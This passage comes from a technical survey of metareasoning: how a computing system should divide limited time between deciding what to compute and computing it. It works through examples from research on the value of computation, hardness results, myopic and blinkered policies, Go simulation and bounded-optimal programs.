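A program can also spend time preparing a calculation, for example by looking for a better way to break the loops in its network, but this leaves less time for the calculation itself. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), Horvitz and Breese use the term "metareasoning-partition problem" for the problem of dividing time well between preparation and calculation.

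Their simplest case has no preparation and only asks when to stop. Let the quality of the result after t seconds be 1 − e^(−0.1t), and let each second of delay cost c. An extra second adds quality at a rate of 0.1e^(−0.1t), which falls to c when

t = 10 ln(0.1/c).

If c, the penalty for delay, is 0.04, the program should compute for 9.16 seconds. If c is 0.08, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, so doubling the penalty cuts the computing time by about three quarters. If c is 0.1 or more, the program should not start computing.

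Now add preparation, and suppose the doctor needs an answer in T seconds. Without preparation, the gap between the bounds shrinks at a rate k of 0.02 per second, roughly the rate in the intensive-care tests. Each second of preparation raises this rate by g = 0.002. If the program prepares for m seconds and calculates for the rest, the remaining gap is

e^(−(k + gm)(T − m)).

The exponent is a product of speed and remaining time. Preparation raises the first factor and lowers the second, and the product is largest when

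m = (T − k/g) / 2.

Since k/g is ten seconds, a program with ten seconds or less should start calculating immediately. With thirty seconds, it should prepare for ten, which leaves a gap of 0.45 instead of the 0.55 it would have without preparing. Preparing for twenty seconds would double the gain in speed but halve the time left to calculate, and the gap would again be 0.55. With a minute, the best preparation time is 25 seconds.

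Breese and Horvitz tested this in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (1990) on programs that look for a good way to group the variables of a network before solving it. During the search, the program compares the value of looking for a better grouping with the value of solving the network using the best one found so far. They found that the benefit of optimising how time is split between searching and solving depended on how the value of an answer declined with delay.

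### Planning while the world moves

A drone that stops to plan still has to stay in the air, and a space probe approaching a comet keeps moving while it computes. For such systems, thinking can change the situation they are thinking about. Lin, Kolobov, Horvitz and colleagues studied this problem in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), for agents that choose an action, see what happens, and choose again.

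At each step the agent can take the action that its current plan recommends, or it can "idle" and improve the plan. Idling carries a penalty and may change the agent's position. Lin and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process in which each state combines the agent's position with the internal state of its planning program. They prove that solving this process takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion. The result has little practical use because constructing the process may require running the planner to completion first, and then the agent no longer has to decide whether to plan.

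They therefore use an approximation. The planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action and lowers it as planning continues. The controller assumes that the agent will think for at most one more cycle. It also assumes that every bound will fall by the same fraction of its previous drop, and that this fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose action A has a bound of 50, which just fell by 4, and action B has a bound of 52, which just fell by 12. The agent would now choose A. If the next drops are more than a quarter of the last ones, B will have the lower bound, so there is a 75 per cent chance that another cycle of computation will change the choice. Averaged over all the possible drops, being able to switch to B saves 2.25. If the agent stays in the same state while it idles, another cycle is worth running when the loss from running it is less than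 2.25.

Lin and colleagues introduced the metareasoning gap to measure how much an agent could gain from controlling its thinking. The gap is the expected cost of following the agent's starting policy divided by the expected cost under the best possible control of thinking and acting. The second figure is hard to compute, so they replaced it with the cost of the best plan when thinking is free, which gives an upper limit on the gap. They tested the controller on a 100 by 100 grid where winds push the agent, running each method 1,000 times in each setting.

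| Test | Expected cost of starting policy | Expected cost of best plan | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy grid, different costs of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Windy grid, different costs of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Very expensive starting cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with an extra helpful wind | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

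On the windy grid, where the gap was largest, the controller beat every simpler rule at every setting. Those rules included thinking for a fixed number of cycles at the start and thinking with a fixed probability at each step. Each did well only when its number of cycles or probability suited the penalties for thinking and acting, while the controller needed no tuning. When both penalties were about ten times as high in the starting cell as elsewhere, the controller moved the agent out after one cycle and planned in cells with lower penalties.

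The controller gained little in the first test in which the wind moved the agent while it was thinking. Most winds blew away from the goal, and thinking for one to three cycles at the start was nearly optimal. The controller did well in many runs, but in some the wind carried the agent into a cell it had never visited. The controller had no record of how the bounds had fallen there, so its rules required more thinking, and the wind pushed the agent further off course.

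When Lin and colleagues had the controller predict several cycles ahead instead of one, the errors accumulated and performance got worse.

Lin and colleagues conclude that their methods excel when the gap is large. The results from the windy grid and the heavily penalized starting cell support this, but the last two tests show the opposite pattern. Adding the helpful wind reduced the upper limit on the gap from 3.8 to 1.8, yet the controller did much better, because an agent that had drifted off course could now recover. They point out that the new wind lowered the gap in the starting cell but raised it in many others, so measuring the gap only at the start can miss much of what an agent could gain by thinking later.

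## Can the value of a computation be worked out in practice?

The exact value of a computation is usually impractical to calculate, because the definition of VOC includes everything the system might compute afterwards. To value the first simulation exactly, a planner has to plan the whole series. This was easy with one uncertain road and a penalty of 0.01 for each simulation. No run could usefully exceed 22 simulations, so the planner had to consider only 276 combinations of successes and failures. With 25 uncertain roads and the same limit of 22 simulations, there are about 1.8 billion billion combinations. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) concludes that finding the best allocation of computation is generally as difficult as solving the original search problem.

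### How hard the exact problem is

A problem with a large number of combinations isn't necessarily hard, since there may be a shortcut. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm showed that three basic problems are NP-hard, which means they probably have no general shortcut. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem in the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

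One problem is dividing computing time among several tasks. A newspaper company has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much any amount of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find the best plan by adding one hour at a time.

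Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of computing steps can reach a given total saving. This holds even if every curve of savings against time is continuous and made of straight segments. The problem becomes easy if each further hour on a city never saves more than the hour before, but many algorithms break this condition because they have a setup phase that brings no improvement. The proof also does not rule out methods that are fast when the numbers involved are small.

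In the newspaper example the company knows what its computing will achieve, but choosing what to evaluate can also be hard because the results are uncertain. Suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites. The first has gold worth 5 with probability 1/8. The second has silver worth 3 and the third has copper worth 2, each with probability 1/2. An empty hole is worth nothing, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has five hours for tests. The silver test takes three hours and the others take two each. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times in 15. The best plan is to test for silver, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. Its average value is 2.28, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper and 2.23 for the best that starts with gold.

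For problems of this kind, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a best plan can start with a given option. The result holds even if each option has at most one test, each test has two possible results, and every value a test can reveal is −1, 0 or 1.

They consider their result about identifying the state of the world the most significant. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but a mistake destroys the robot, so it walks away unless it knows what the gap is. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because no other test can identify the gap on its own. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object and listening for it to land. That test never identifies the gap on its own, but the robot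 can use the result to choose the next test, which raises the expected payoff from 1/3 to 5/12.

Choosing such tests well enough to reach a given expected payoff is NP-hard even when the state of the world determines the answer to every test. When a test can have different answers in the same state, the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take a very long time. Its hardest problems are probably harder than any in NP. The proof shows that a fast method for choosing tests would also find the best strategy in a game where a player and chance take turns setting the variables of a logical formula.

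### When each computation has a price

These results concern computing time that is limited but otherwise free. Conitzer and Sandholm left open the case in which each step has a price, which is the case that Russell and Wefald's formula describes. Later work on a problem from economics covers one version of it. In Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem of 1979, a searcher faces several closed boxes with independent prizes, pays to open each one, and may keep one prize. Weitzman found a simple optimal rule. Each box gets a score τ at which the expected gain from opening it equals the price,

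E[max(0, v − τ)] = c,

where v is the unknown prize and c the price of opening the box. The searcher opens boxes in order of their scores and stops when the best prize so far exceeds every remaining score.

Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking its prize, but a driver can take a road that the planner has never examined. Because of this freedom, Weitzman's scores can pick the wrong option to examine first, as in a three-option example from Hay and colleagues. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, option 3 has a known value, and each examination subtracts 0.2. Weitzman's scores are 1.1 for option 1 and 1.35 for option 2, so a system that had to examine an option before choosing it should start with option 2, whether option 3 is worth 0 or 1. But if option 3 is worth 0 and the system may choose an option without examining it, it can examine option 1 and,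 if that is bad, take option 2 unexamined. This raises the value of starting with option 1 from 0.95 to 1.05, which is more than the 1.01 from starting with option 2.

*Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the searcher may take a box without opening it, even if every prize is 0, 1/2 or 1. The paper also gives a method that, for any fixed margin of error, finds a policy whose expected payoff is within that margin of the best, in time polynomial in the number of boxes.

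Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, found that the best policy has a simple form. The searcher opens boxes in a fixed order and compares the best prize so far with a threshold before each step. If the prize exceeds the threshold, the searcher switches to Weitzman's rule for the remaining boxes. If no prize is ever large enough, the searcher takes one particular box unopened. Finding the right order is the hard part. Beyhaghi and Cai also prove that the best policy from a short list of simpler ones always achieves at least 80 per cent of the optimum. Each policy on the list sets aside in advance at most one box, which the searcher may take only unopened.

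The exact problem can be hard while good approximations are easy to find, at least when one examination reveals everything about an option. Hardness results also describe the worst case. Conitzer and Sandholm say their results are evidence that the policies decision theory recommends are not always feasible, not an argument against metareasoning.

Lin and colleagues found that metareasoning takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner. This is consistent with the previous point because their controller only decides when to pause a planner whose steps have a fixed order. They also compare its running time with a complete run of the planner, which can itself take extremely long.

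### Looking one step ahead

The usual remedy is the myopic policy, which ignores later computations. In state s, it gives a computation E the value

Q(s, E) = −c + E[max_i μ_i(s′)],

where s′ is the state after the result arrives and μ_i(s′) is the estimated utility of option i in that state. If no computation has a value above max_i μ_i(s), the utility of the option that looks best now, the policy stops. It needs to consider only the possible results of one step, which is usually easy.

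The myopic policy lost very little in the earlier train example, but a small change to the example makes the policy useless. Suppose the main road gets the driver to the station in time on 70 per cent of days, and the planner again considers every success rate for the back road equally likely. One successful simulation raises the estimate for the back road from 1/2 to 2/3, still below 0.7. The driver would take the main road whatever the result, so under the myopic policy the simulation has no value and the planner stops at once.

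Two successes in a row have a probability of 1/3 and raise the estimate to 3/4. The driver would then switch and gain 0.05, so planning two steps ahead gains 0.05/3, or about 0.017, on average. The planner always runs the first simulation but runs the second only if the first succeeds, so it runs 1.5 simulations on average. The plan is therefore worthwhile if c is below 1/90, or about 0.011. The best policy still simulates when c is slightly higher, up to about 0.0136, because a third simulation is also worth running after two successes.

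The myopic policy runs no simulations, however little time they take. If they took no time, the planner could learn the back road's success rate exactly and raise the driver's average chance of catching the train from 0.7 to 0.745. Planning two steps ahead solves this problem but not similar ones. If the main road succeeded on 90 per cent of days, the back road would need nine straight successes in simulation to look better, so a planner that looked eight steps ahead would still run no simulations.

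The same failure can occur when the stakes are high. In a test problem from *Learning to select computations*, an official must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and leaving people in a city that is badly hit costs 20, so the official should evacuate if the risk is above 5 per cent. The estimated risk for each city starts at 10 per cent. If one simulation shows the city escaping serious damage, the estimate falls to exactly 5 per cent. Evacuating and staying then have equal expected costs, so the result saves nothing. A second such result lowers the risk to 3.3 per cent and the expected cost of staying to 0.67. Both simulations turn out this way 85.5 per cent of the time, so running the pair reduces the expected cost by 0.285 per city. A myopic policy assigns no value to the first simulation for any city.

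### When stopping early is safe

Hay and colleagues prove that if the myopic policy computes in some state, the best policy computes there too. The best policy could perform one computation and then stop, so if that plan beats stopping immediately, the best plan does too. The myopic policy can therefore stop too early but never too late, although it may still choose the wrong computation.

The other theorem gives a condition under which the myopic policy is right to stop. If the myopic policy stops in every state of a set that no computation can lead out of, the best policy also stops in every state of that set. In the example with the 0.7 road, the myopic policy stops at the start, but after one success it would continue if c were below 0.033, the average gain from a second simulation. The theorem therefore applies only when c is at least 0.033. Stopping at once is right for any c above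 about 0.0136, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

For one uncertain option and a known option with success rate λ, Hay and colleagues use the second theorem to show that the best policy never runs more than

λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

simulations. With λ = 0.7 and c = 0.01, the limit is 18. Computing the best policy by working backwards from such a limit takes time proportional to 1/c², which is practical if each simulation is expensive or the decision is important.

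They also prove that computing is worthwhile when the known alternative's value lies within a single interval, and that the system should stop when it lies outside. With the back road and c = 0.01, the planner should run its first simulation if the main road's success rate is between about 0.27 and 0.73. Below this range the back road is probably better, and above it the main road probably is.

### Examining one option at a time

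The blinkered policy of Hay and colleagues corrects the myopic policy's main error while keeping the calculation manageable. It requires the options to be independent and each computation to inform the planner about only one of them. For each option, the policy calculates how much the planner could gain from any number of computations about that option alone, given that it could instead take the best other option at its current estimated value. The planner then performs the computation with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats the calculation.

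This replaces one enormous problem with many problems like those above, each with a single uncertain option. The planner can solve them in advance. Hay and colleagues did so for 129 evenly spaced values of the alternative and interpolated between them. Solving them takes longer as c gets smaller, but the time doesn't depend on the number of options.

With the 0.7 road, the blinkered policy is the best one because only one option is uncertain. It also makes the right first choice in both versions of the three-option example. When option 3 is worth 0, the policy assigns a value of 1.05 to examining option 1 and 0.80 to examining option 2. When option 3 is worth 1, the values are 1.05 and 1.175. The order reverses because the policy compares each option with its best alternative.

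The policy can still fail when the planner needs to examine two options. Suppose option A is worth −1 or 1 and option B is worth −0.1 or 1.9, with both values of each option equally likely, and each examination subtracts 0.1. Taking B without examining anything is worth 0.9 on average. Examining only A or only B is worth 0.85, so the blinkered policy takes B unexamined. But examining B first, and then A if B turns out to be worth −0.1, is worth 1.025. The blinkered policy misses this plan because it only evaluates plans that examine a single option.

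Hay and colleagues compared policies on a problem with 25 options of unknown success rate. They ran 1,000 trials and measured how far each policy fell short of the best option, plus the penalties for its simulations. The blinkered policy did best by a wide margin. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty for each simulation fell, because it soon reached states in which no single simulation result could change its choice.

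### Simulating Go

The blinkered policy needs a probability model of the options, which is often unavailable. For example, a program that plays Go has no reliable prior for how often each possible move will win. For such cases, Hay and colleagues derived upper limits on the value of further simulations that hold for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. If the current best option α has average result X_α, then N more simulations of a rival i, which has average X_i after n_i simulations, are worth at most

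(2N(1 − X_α)/n_i) · exp(−1.37 (X_α − X_i)² n_i).

The limit is low if the rival is far behind or the planner has already simulated it many times. A similar formula limits the value of simulating the leader, since doing so is useful only if the leader might fall behind the second-best option. The policy simulates whichever option has the highest limit.

Suppose the leader has won 60 per cent of 100 simulations, one rival 50 per cent of 100, and another 40 per cent of ten. The limit on the value per simulation is about 0.0025 for the leader, 0.0020 for the first rival and 0.046 for the second. The second rival's limit is the highest because ten results are weak evidence that it is worse, so the policy simulates it next. In 10,000 trials with 25 options and budgets of 200 to 2,000 simulations, UCB1 was always considerably worse than policies based on such limits.

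Hay and colleagues then tested the idea in Pachi, a strong Go program, on a 9×9 board. They used the limits to choose which first move to simulate and UCT to choose the moves after that. Simulations at those later moves help to estimate the value of a position rather than to choose a move there, and they had no better rule for that. Their program also stopped simulating when the limit per simulation fell below a threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. The threshold serves as the cost of a simulation, which here is the value of having one more simulation later in the game. They chose it by trying different values in 1,000-game matches.

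With a threshold of one in a million, the value-based program nearly always did better than UCT, and with 10,000 simulations per move it won 64 per cent of games. The advantage was largest for intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were few simulations and the saved simulations added little when there were many. The test combined a new way to select simulations with a new stopping rule, so the 64 per cent does not measure either change alone. The opponent was strong, but it was not Pachi's most powerful version.

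### What the shortcuts leave out

Tuisov helps explain why using a different rule at the first move could improve on UCT. He derives UCT from the exact value of computation in three steps. He replaces the full value with the myopic value, then the effect on the first move with the effect on the choice at each position along the way, and finally the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move. The result is quick to compute, but it doesn't account for how far apart the first moves are or how likely a change deep in the tree is to affect the choice among them. The limits in the Go program restore some of this information.

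Tuisov derives a version of A* in a similar way. Suppose a planner's best complete route takes eleven minutes. One partial route has taken four minutes and has an estimated six left, for a total of ten. Another has taken seven and has an estimated five left, for a total of twelve. Suppose also that each total is equally likely to be right, two minutes too high or two minutes too low. Finishing the first route would then improve on eleven minutes by an average of 1.33 minutes, and finishing the second by 0.33. If the errors have the same distribution for every partial route, the route with the smallest total always has the greatest expected improvement, and A* extends that route.

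This derivation treats each extension as if it revealed the whole remaining route, and it assumes every extension takes the same amount of computation. It gives an order in which to extend routes but no rule for stopping. It also doesn't prove that the final route is the shortest, which A* guarantees by other means.

Another shortcut, choosing the computation expected to provide the most information, can fail because information about the right choice can have little effect on the outcome. Suppose the planner is equally unsure which of two lanes is faster, and the wrong lane adds six seconds. It also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a bridge is closed, and a wrong guess about the bridge adds ten minutes. Checking the lanes gives one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss, and saves three seconds on average. Checking the bridge gives less than half a bit but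 saves a minute on average. Tuisov proves that choosing by information can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. But a computation that gives very little information about everything that affects the loss can't be worth much if the possible loss is bounded and the planner stops right after it.

### Learning the value of a computation

A designer can let a system learn an approximation from practice instead of deriving one by hand. *Learning to select computations* introduced a method for this, Bayesian metalevel policy search. It relies on two quantities that are much easier to estimate than the exact value, a computation's myopic benefit and the value of perfect information. If decisions improve on average with more computing, the computation's benefit, before subtracting the time and other resources it uses, is at least the first and at most the second. For the back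 road compared with the 0.7 road, the benefit must be between 0 and 0.045.

The method estimates the VOC as a weighted combination,

VOC ≈ w₁ · VOI₁ + w₂ · VPI + w₃ · VPI_sub − w₄ · cost.

VOI₁ is the myopic benefit before subtracting the computation's cost, and VPI is the value of knowing every unknown quantity in the planner's model. VPI_sub is the value of knowing only the quantities relevant to the computation, such as the success rate of the road being simulated. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because a computation may lead to others whose costs also count.

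The system solves many practice problems with an initial set of weights and records the average reward after costs. A search procedure called Bayesian optimisation then uses these averages to choose the next weights to try. The search often takes fewer than ten rounds because it has only three free numbers to learn. In the 0.7 example, a total weight of 0.5 on perfect information and 1.65 on cost would make the planner start simulating at exactly the right costs, even though the myopic benefit is zero.

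In one test, the only decision was when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction. The learned policy was never more than 5.2 per cent worse than the best policy. When the best policy required more than one observation, the learned policy beat the myopic one by 20 per cent on average. Fitting the weights to the exact values also showed when a myopic policy is good enough. When the penalty for computing was low, the best fit gave most of the weight to perfect information, but when it was high, the myopic benefit minus the penalty predicted the exact value perfectly.

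Two further tests were choosing among two to five options and planning a path through a branching tree. The table shows the average reward after subtracting a penalty for computing.

| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | not computed for larger trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
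| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | not tested |
| Compute as much as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy did slightly better at choosing an option. In the planning test, one computation can affect several paths, which breaks the policy's assumption of independence, so the table shows a modified version for that test. The deep Q-network, a general-purpose learning method that uses a neural network, did worse than the learned weights despite having more than five times as many practice problems. This suggests that much of the learned policy's success came from the quantities it combines.

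The planning test also showed how quickly exact solutions become impractical. On the two smallest tree sizes, the learned policy achieved 98.4 per cent of the best possible reward. For a tree with one more level, calculating the best policy would have taken well over six hours.

A metalevel controller has to save more computing than it uses. In the tornado problem, which tested this, the official had 24 hours on one supercomputer, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing a simulation took about one millisecond with ten cities and three milliseconds with thirty. Even under the cautious assumption that each choice took 3.6 seconds, choosing displaced at most one simulation. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, and the benefit was larger with thirty cities. Dividing them evenly is an easy rule to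 beat, though, and the comparison leaves out the time spent learning the weights. The method is therefore most useful when a system faces many similar problems and its ordinary computations are slow.

The method has two other limitations. The time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. The controller also needs an accurate model of what its own computations do, and it can't learn that model by this method.

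Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, converted learned metalevel policies into flowcharts that show people which information to look up and when to stop. The flowcharts improved people's planning in three large experiments. In a fourth, they helped more than training with feedback on performance.

Others have built the decision to continue computing into neural networks. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) trains language models on reasoning chains selected by an estimate of their value, while *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies the idea to a model that predicts the results of possible plans. For each step of each plan, the network can refine its prediction up to four times, and it continues while the expected gain from one more refinement is above a threshold. This myopic rule can stop before a series of refinements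 that would be useful only together. *DeepJEPA* defines the value of a refinement by its effect on the task, but it trains the decision to continue on how much each refinement reduces the prediction error, even though a more accurate prediction may not change which plan is chosen.

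## Does the best program for a limited machine choose its computations while it runs?

A controller that decides whether to continue a computation uses some of the time it is meant to save. The driver waits while the planner scores routes and while it decides whether to score another. Adding a second controller to limit the first doesn't help, because something must then decide how long the second may run. The economist John Conlisk described this regress in 1996. If solving a problem P takes effort, one should solve a larger problem F(P), which takes into account the effort of solving P. But solving F(P) takes effort too, so one should solve F(F(P)), and so on. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, observes that researchers who account for the effort of thinking almost always stop at F(P) and assume that it is good enough.

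Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided the regress by optimising the whole program in advance instead of each decision as it comes up.

### Four standards of rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four standards a designer could set for an intelligent system. The paper uses "agent" for anything that receives inputs and produces outputs, so a route planner whose only action is to display a route counts as one.

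Perfect rationality means taking, at every moment, the action with the highest expected utility given the inputs so far. A perfectly rational system would have to compute each action instantly, so none exists outside trivial environments.

Calculative rationality requires only that the system eventually return the action that was best when it started computing. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end meets this standard, but Russell and Subramanian suggest that it may take 10^50 times too long, so it would lose on time before it chose a move.

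Metalevel rationality means choosing the best sequence of computations for each decision, allowing for the time they take. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's "type II rationality" this way, and it is the ideal behind the value of computation. It leaves out the time needed to choose the computations, and that choice is often harder than the original problem.

A program has bounded optimality if it is the best program that a given machine can run in a given range of situations. Horvitz used the term in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian later gave it a precise definition.

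### The best program for a machine

The definition is

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E).

M is the machine. In each time step it carries out a limited number of instructions, updates its memory and produces an action, which may be to do nothing yet. L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and l is one of them. E is the range of situations the program may face, together with their probabilities. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running l on M in those situations:

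V(l, M, E) = Σ_j p_j U(h_j).

Here p_j is the probability of situation j, h_j is everything that happens in the outside world when M runs l in that situation, and U is the utility of that history. "Argmax" gives the program with the highest V.

The formula accounts for time spent computing through the history h_j, so it has no separate penalty for computation. If a program computes for too long, the ferry leaves, and h_j is a history in which the driver missed it. Time spent on metareasoning affects the history in the same way as time spent scoring routes, so V reflects every level of control in the program. A program that spends too long on metareasoning has a lower V than a better program, so no further level is needed to judge whether a program has done so.

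The designer chooses the program before it runs, and this changes which ways of thinking count as good. Russell and Subramanian point out that a crude rule of thumb is hard to justify if a system is judged on one decision at a time, since a better sequence of computations usually exists for that decision. A designer can justify the rule because it does well on average and takes little time to apply. Judging by one decision and judging by the average are the same only if the designer is building a program for a single decision in a single situation.

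Russell (2017) goes further in *Defining Intelligence* and argues that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a limited system, because defining one would mean saying what the system should do when it can't calculate what to do. He thinks we can only ask which configuration of the system would do best on average.

### Why the best program may have no controller

The definition compares programs by their results and places no conditions on how they work. U is part of the designer's problem, and the program doesn't have to represent it or contain a metalevel controller. The best program will contain a controller only if it improves the results by more than the time it uses worsens them.

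In the first train example, where each simulated drive subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, the best policy decides after each simulation whether to run another. This policy is worth 0.577 if those decisions take no time. A program that always runs one simulation and recommends the back road if the simulated drive succeeds is worth 0.573. One is the best fixed number of simulations, since always running two is worth 0.563 and always three is worth 0.570.

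Checking the results may also take time, but the planner needs only one check to keep almost all of the advantage. It runs two simulations, and runs a third only if they disagree. Before counting the time for the check, this program beats the single simulation by 0.0033, which is a third of the penalty for running a simulation. So if a check takes more than about a third as long as a simulation, the best program runs one simulation and never checks whether to run another.

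Comparing two results takes almost no time, so on most machines the best program would include the check. But if a controller worked out the policy afresh for each driver by going through all 276 combinations of successes and failures, it would do worse than the single simulation unless each combination took less than about one eight-hundredth as long as a simulation. The designer can instead go through the combinations once and store the result as a short rule. The program then still chooses computations at run time, but it doesn't calculate what they are worth.

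### When a single procedure is best

Russell and Subramanian wanted to show that a designer can find a bounded-optimal program and prove that it is one. They did so for a very simple kind of machine, whose programs are built from ready-made decision procedures. Each procedure is a black box that recommends an action. It has a fixed running time t_i and a fixed quality q_i, the expected utility of following its recommendation immediately. A program is a list of procedures, which the machine runs in order on the same input. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the best procedure that has finished.

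A planner might have two procedures. The quick one has quality 0.4 and takes one second, and the slow one has quality 0.7 and takes five.

If the driver's departure time is known exactly, the planner should run only the best procedure that can finish by then. With four seconds it should run the quick one, and with five or more the slow one. Running both can't help, because the driver follows only one recommendation. The same holds for any number of procedures, because the value of a list is the quality of one of the procedures that finished, and running that procedure alone gives the same value.

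If there is no deadline but each second costs c, the value of a list is its highest quality minus c times its total running time. The best program is again a single procedure, the one with the largest

q_i − c·t_i.

The best program for the planner therefore runs the slow procedure if c is below 0.075 and the quick one if c is higher. Running both would be worth 0.7 − 6c, which is always less than the 0.7 − 5c from the slow procedure alone.

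In this model, c therefore matters a great deal to the designer's choice of procedure. When c rises past 0.075, the designer should replace one fixed procedure with another, but the program still has nothing to decide while it runs.

### An uncertain deadline

The result changes if the driver may leave at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely. When the driver leaves, the machine receives a signal and can show its best recommendation immediately. If nothing has finished by then, the outcome is worth 0.

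The quick procedure finishes in time with probability 0.9, so on its own it is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The slow one finishes in time with probability 0.5 and is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the planner runs the quick one and then the slow one, the slow one finishes after six seconds. The driver leaves between the first and sixth seconds with probability 0.5 and after the sixth with probability 0.4, so the sequence is worth

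0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.48.

The order matters because the quick procedure adds nothing if it runs after the slow one, which has already given the machine a better recommendation.

Running a quick procedure first isn't always an improvement, since it delays the slow one. With a deadline spread evenly over L seconds, the quick procedure provides an answer during the t₂ seconds that the slow one takes, which adds q₁t₂/L. The delay of t₁ seconds subtracts q₂t₁/L. Provided that both can finish within L seconds, running the quick one first therefore pays only if

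q₁/t₁ > q₂/t₂,

which means that the quick procedure must deliver more quality per second. Here the figures are 0.4 and 0.14. In Russell and Subramanian's own example, the procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, so all three deliver 0.1 per second. With the same deadline, running the first and then the second is worth 0.25, exactly as much as running the second alone.

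The designer fixes the best sequence before the machine receives any input. The amount of computing varies from one driver to the next, but only because drivers leave at different times. The machine never compares continuing with stopping, because the signal tells it when to answer. Without a signal, the program would risk missing the deadline each time it continued. Russell and Subramanian leave that case aside, comparing it to deciding whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk being "scooped".

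They also show how to find the best sequence. At least one best sequence has its procedures in order of increasing quality, so the designer only needs to choose which procedures to include. With 40 procedures, there are still about a trillion possible sequences. A method that builds the best sequence step by step takes time proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is now their total running time. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, and so on up to 40 seconds, n²L is about 1.3 million.

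Russell and Subramanian tested such a set in a simulation of a mail-sorting machine. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can run any of 40 neural networks, and the slower networks are more accurate. It can also reject a letter immediately. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. As the arrival times became less regular, the sequence did better than the single network, and its performance hardly changed. The networks' accuracy came from an assumed formula, so the test shows how much a good sequence could gain if real networks followed a similar curve.

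### What these theorems can and cannot show

Two features of the model rule out any benefit from choosing computations at run time. First, a procedure's quality depends only on its running time, as Russell and Subramanian mention in a footnote, and is the same for every input. When a network finishes reading a postcode, the machine has a recommendation but no new information about whether the next network is worth running. Second, the machine can run only fixed lists, so even if the results did contain useful information, no program in L_M could use it to choose the next procedure.

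The theorems therefore show that limited time or expensive computing is not enough to make run-time selection worthwhile. The system must also be able to learn something as it runs that changes which computation is best. The train planner can, because two simulations that disagree make a third worth running. A mail sorter might also be able to if some postcodes were harder to read than others. The theorems don't apply to either case.

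### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to details. Replacing one instruction with a slightly faster one could mean that a program is no longer the best. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem when they compare ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors and asking how running time grows with the size of the problem. Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. On average, a program l has this property if there is some number k such that

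V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E)

for every program l′, where kM is a machine k times as fast as M. A program that falls short is then "basically along the right lines" if it just needs a faster machine.

The definition uses a faster machine instead of giving the program more time because programs may control their own running time and the world changes while they run. For an ordinary algorithm, the two changes are equivalent. A worst-case version of the definition requires the inequality only for sufficiently complex environments, and compares each program's lowest utility at each level of complexity. An algorithm that is optimal in the usual sense, up to a constant factor, is a special case of this version. The looser standard also allows more general results, including a single program that can handle any deadline signalled to it if its machine is at least four times as fast.

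For the planner with the uncertain deadline, the best sequence is worth 0.48 and the slow procedure alone is worth 0.35. The looser standard ignores this difference because, on a machine 1.6 times as fast, the slow procedure would finish in just over three seconds and also be worth 0.48. The slow procedure is therefore asymptotically bounded optimal. The quick procedure alone isn't, because it is worth less than 0.4 on any machine.

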